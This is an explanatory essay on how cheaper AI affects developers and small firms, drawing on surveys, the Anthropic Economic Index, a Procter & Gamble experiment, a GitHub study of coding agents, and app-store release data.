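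Most developers who use open models also have to maintain them. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But open models reached production (use in a working product) 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint about open models was the cost of computing (27% of developers), followed by security and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

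Cost doesn't seem to be what drives people away, however. Developers who had given up on open models complained no more about cost than those who still used them, but they complained more about the work of operating them. Company size also made little difference to whether an open model reached production, which Mozilla takes as a sign that the problem is poor tools, not small budgets. If Mozilla is right, better tools would help small teams more than further cuts in chip prices.

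### Do users get better with practice?

A customer who pays for failed attempts can save money by learning to write better requests. Anthropic (2026) looked for this kind of learning in its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude. It used a sample of a million conversations and requests from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

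Experienced users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They also used Claude for different work, more of it professional, so Anthropic compared people within the same narrow type of task, such as corporate financial analysis. The difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the purpose and the user's country.

In the earlier invented example, a good result cost $20, mostly for checking. A 4-point gain in the success rate, from 50% to 54%, lowers that cost to $18.52, which saves nearly as much as a 90% cut in the price of the model.

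But the experienced users may have been better from the start. People who signed up early may be more skilled with computers, and those who got poor results probably left before Anthropic took its sample. Adjusting for the task doesn't remove either problem. Anthropic acknowledges both and says only that its findings are consistent with learning by doing. Following the same people from their first week would be a much better test.

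Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, did something close to this with programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They followed people who started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release, so everyone in the group reached each week of practice at about the same date. Their extra output shrank and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and it rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete tool in 2022, whose underlying model didn't change for months, showed no growth after an initial burst.

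Demirer and colleagues conclude that the growing gains came mainly from better models rather than practice. They measured how much code people saved, and practice might improve someone's work without producing more of it. Still, a jump at the release of a new model is stronger evidence than a difference between two groups who chose to sign up at different times. So far, newcomers seem to get most of the improvement as soon as experienced users do.

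If practice matters, people who start late will have a disadvantage that cheaper models can't remove. Anthropic finds that usage per person has become slightly more concentrated among countries, with the top 20 accounting for 48% of it in February 2026, up from 45% in its previous report. Usage is still evening out across US states, but more slowly, and Anthropic now expects them to reach roughly equal usage in five to nine years instead of two to five.

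### One person with AI, or two without?

Small teams often lack specialists that a large company would have. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble that tested whether AI could fill this gap. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming, and proposed a new product, package or way of selling.

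The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing how they were produced. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above the average for people who worked alone without AI.

| | Proposals | Quality |
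|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. If scores follow a bell curve, an average proposal from one person with AI would beat about 64% of proposals from people working alone without AI, and an average proposal from a pair without AI would beat about 60% of them.

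AI also made up for some missing expertise. Researchers working without it tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used it. AI was less useful for choosing among ideas. Most of the improvement came from better initial ideas, and people's judgement still mattered in picking the best.

When AI was available, a second person added only 0.02 standard deviations to the average. After the researchers adjusted for experience and other differences, pairs with AI did 0.09 standard deviations better than individuals with AI. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the second person helped, so it doesn't establish that colleagues are unnecessary. The researchers also couldn't show that pairs with AI did better than pairs without it.

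The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of AI. Only the groups with AI had an hour's training in using it, and they wrote much longer proposals, which may have impressed the evaluators. On the other hand, the experiment used GPT-4, which is far weaker than the models people can use now.

This study is a poor guide to whether a small company could compete with Procter & Gamble. The participants had worked there for 10 to 12 years on average and followed the company's methods for developing products. They only had to write a proposal, and the company would make the product and get it into shops. An outsider with the same tool would have none of that help.

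### From code to finished software

What happens after the proposal is easier to see in programming, because programmers leave a public record at almost every stage. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 programmers between 2022 and 2026. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similar person who had been active exactly a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed. They used the previous year to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI without the researchers knowing.

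The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the user; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. In the table, a commit is a saved batch of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, a repository holds one project's code, and a release is a version packaged for use. Each figure is the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

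| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The last column adds the separate effects together. Its figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release themselves.

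Some of the increase could be due to timing, since people often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits after people adopted it. Interactive agents had an effect almost five times as large, so timing can explain only a small part of the increase.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an equation like the earlier one for researchers and chips. The output of each stage depends on what arrives from the stage before, with a weight of 0.75, and on human effort at that stage, with a weight of 0.25. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, so more code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. If the amount arriving at a stage rises by a factor of u and human effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by a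 factor of

(0.75 · u^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each of the five steps from lines of code to releases gives a 9.1% increase in releases, close to the 10% in the table. With unlimited code, the formula gives only 9.5%, so autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

The equation closely matches the autocomplete results because Demirer and colleagues chose its two values to fit them, and they call it highly stylised. The equation is more informative about agents. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the largest increase that extra code alone could produce in this model, so they probably also help with later stages. If future agents do more of the reviewing and releasing, the gap between code and finished software should narrow.

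In an experiment METR ran between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools (METR, 2026). The result may be out of date, and it applies to people who were already very good at the work. METR began a larger experiment that August but considers its data unreliable, because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers may gain the most from AI, so leaving them out would make the benefit look too small.

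Less active programmers gained the most in percentage terms. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the quarter of programmers who had been least active, and by 62% in the most active quarter. The least active had averaged 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so the first group gained about 0.9 commits a week and the second about 12.8. As with training budgets, cheaper AI can give people with little a larger percentage gain while the absolute gap grows.

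The release figures also exclude people who used AI to publish their first program, an important group here. To calculate a percentage increase, Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool.

Some of these newcomers do appear in app store data. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and the number climbed to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. On Google Play, monthly releases of new apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after a long decline.

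But customers didn't use more new software. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals stayed roughly flat for Apple and Google and kept falling for Chrome. If the number of new apps doubles while total use stays flat, the average new app gets half as much use.

The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months also rose during 2025, from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues infer that most of the extra apps don't reach users. That may be slightly too pessimistic. If monthly releases rise from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps still rises from 10,500 to 14,000. This is only a rough check because the figures don't cover exactly the same months, but it suggests that somewhat more developers may be finding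 a small audience even though the total audience hasn't grown.

The extra apps may be worse, or users may have no good way to find them, and the data don't show which. It may also be too early to tell, since agents had been in wide use for little more than a year. The evidence on books is slightly more encouraging. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that new releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 and average quality fell, but that readers benefited somewhat from the many extra titles with small readerships.

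App store data also leave out software that people write for themselves. A shop owner who uses an agent to build a stock-keeping program benefits even if nobody else ever sees it. Programs like this could be one of the largest gains from AI for small businesses.

### What is still scarce

People who check other people's work already have more to review. AI World (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 in a million repositories of critical open-source software. Maintainers rejected a smaller share of contributions than before, so the quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. But they faced more invalid bug reports. Every contribution also takes time to review, and a project with one maintainer can't hire another just because code has become easier to write.

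Users' attention is also scarce, so companies that already have customers have an advantage. A large software company can show a new feature to its users the day it is ready, whereas an unknown developer has to compete in a store with twice as many new apps as before.

Small firms may not get access to the best models even if they can pay for them. When a developer offers its most capable system only to selected customers, a small firm is probably less likely to be chosen. A small security company without access would have to use an open-weight model that is months behind in hacking ability. Valuable work also tends to use more computation. In a later edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third.

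Skilled judgement may be the hardest of these to buy. In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users for the same edition, many respondents, especially more experienced ones, said that AI lacks judgement and management ability. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but it fits the result at Procter & Gamble, where AI improved the ideas more than it improved the choice among them.

Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi argue in Hindustan Times that this will matter most in countries far from the AI frontier. A company can copy a model as often as it likes, but training a capable scientist or teacher still takes decades. They cite a 2024 assessment of over 2.1 million Indian schoolchildren that found weak basic skills in the later grades, especially in mathematics. Cheap AI won't by itself teach those children to question or check its answers. Kapoor and Zutshi offer no direct evidence that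 better-educated countries get more out of AI, but people who can't tell good answers from bad ones will gain little from cheaper answers.
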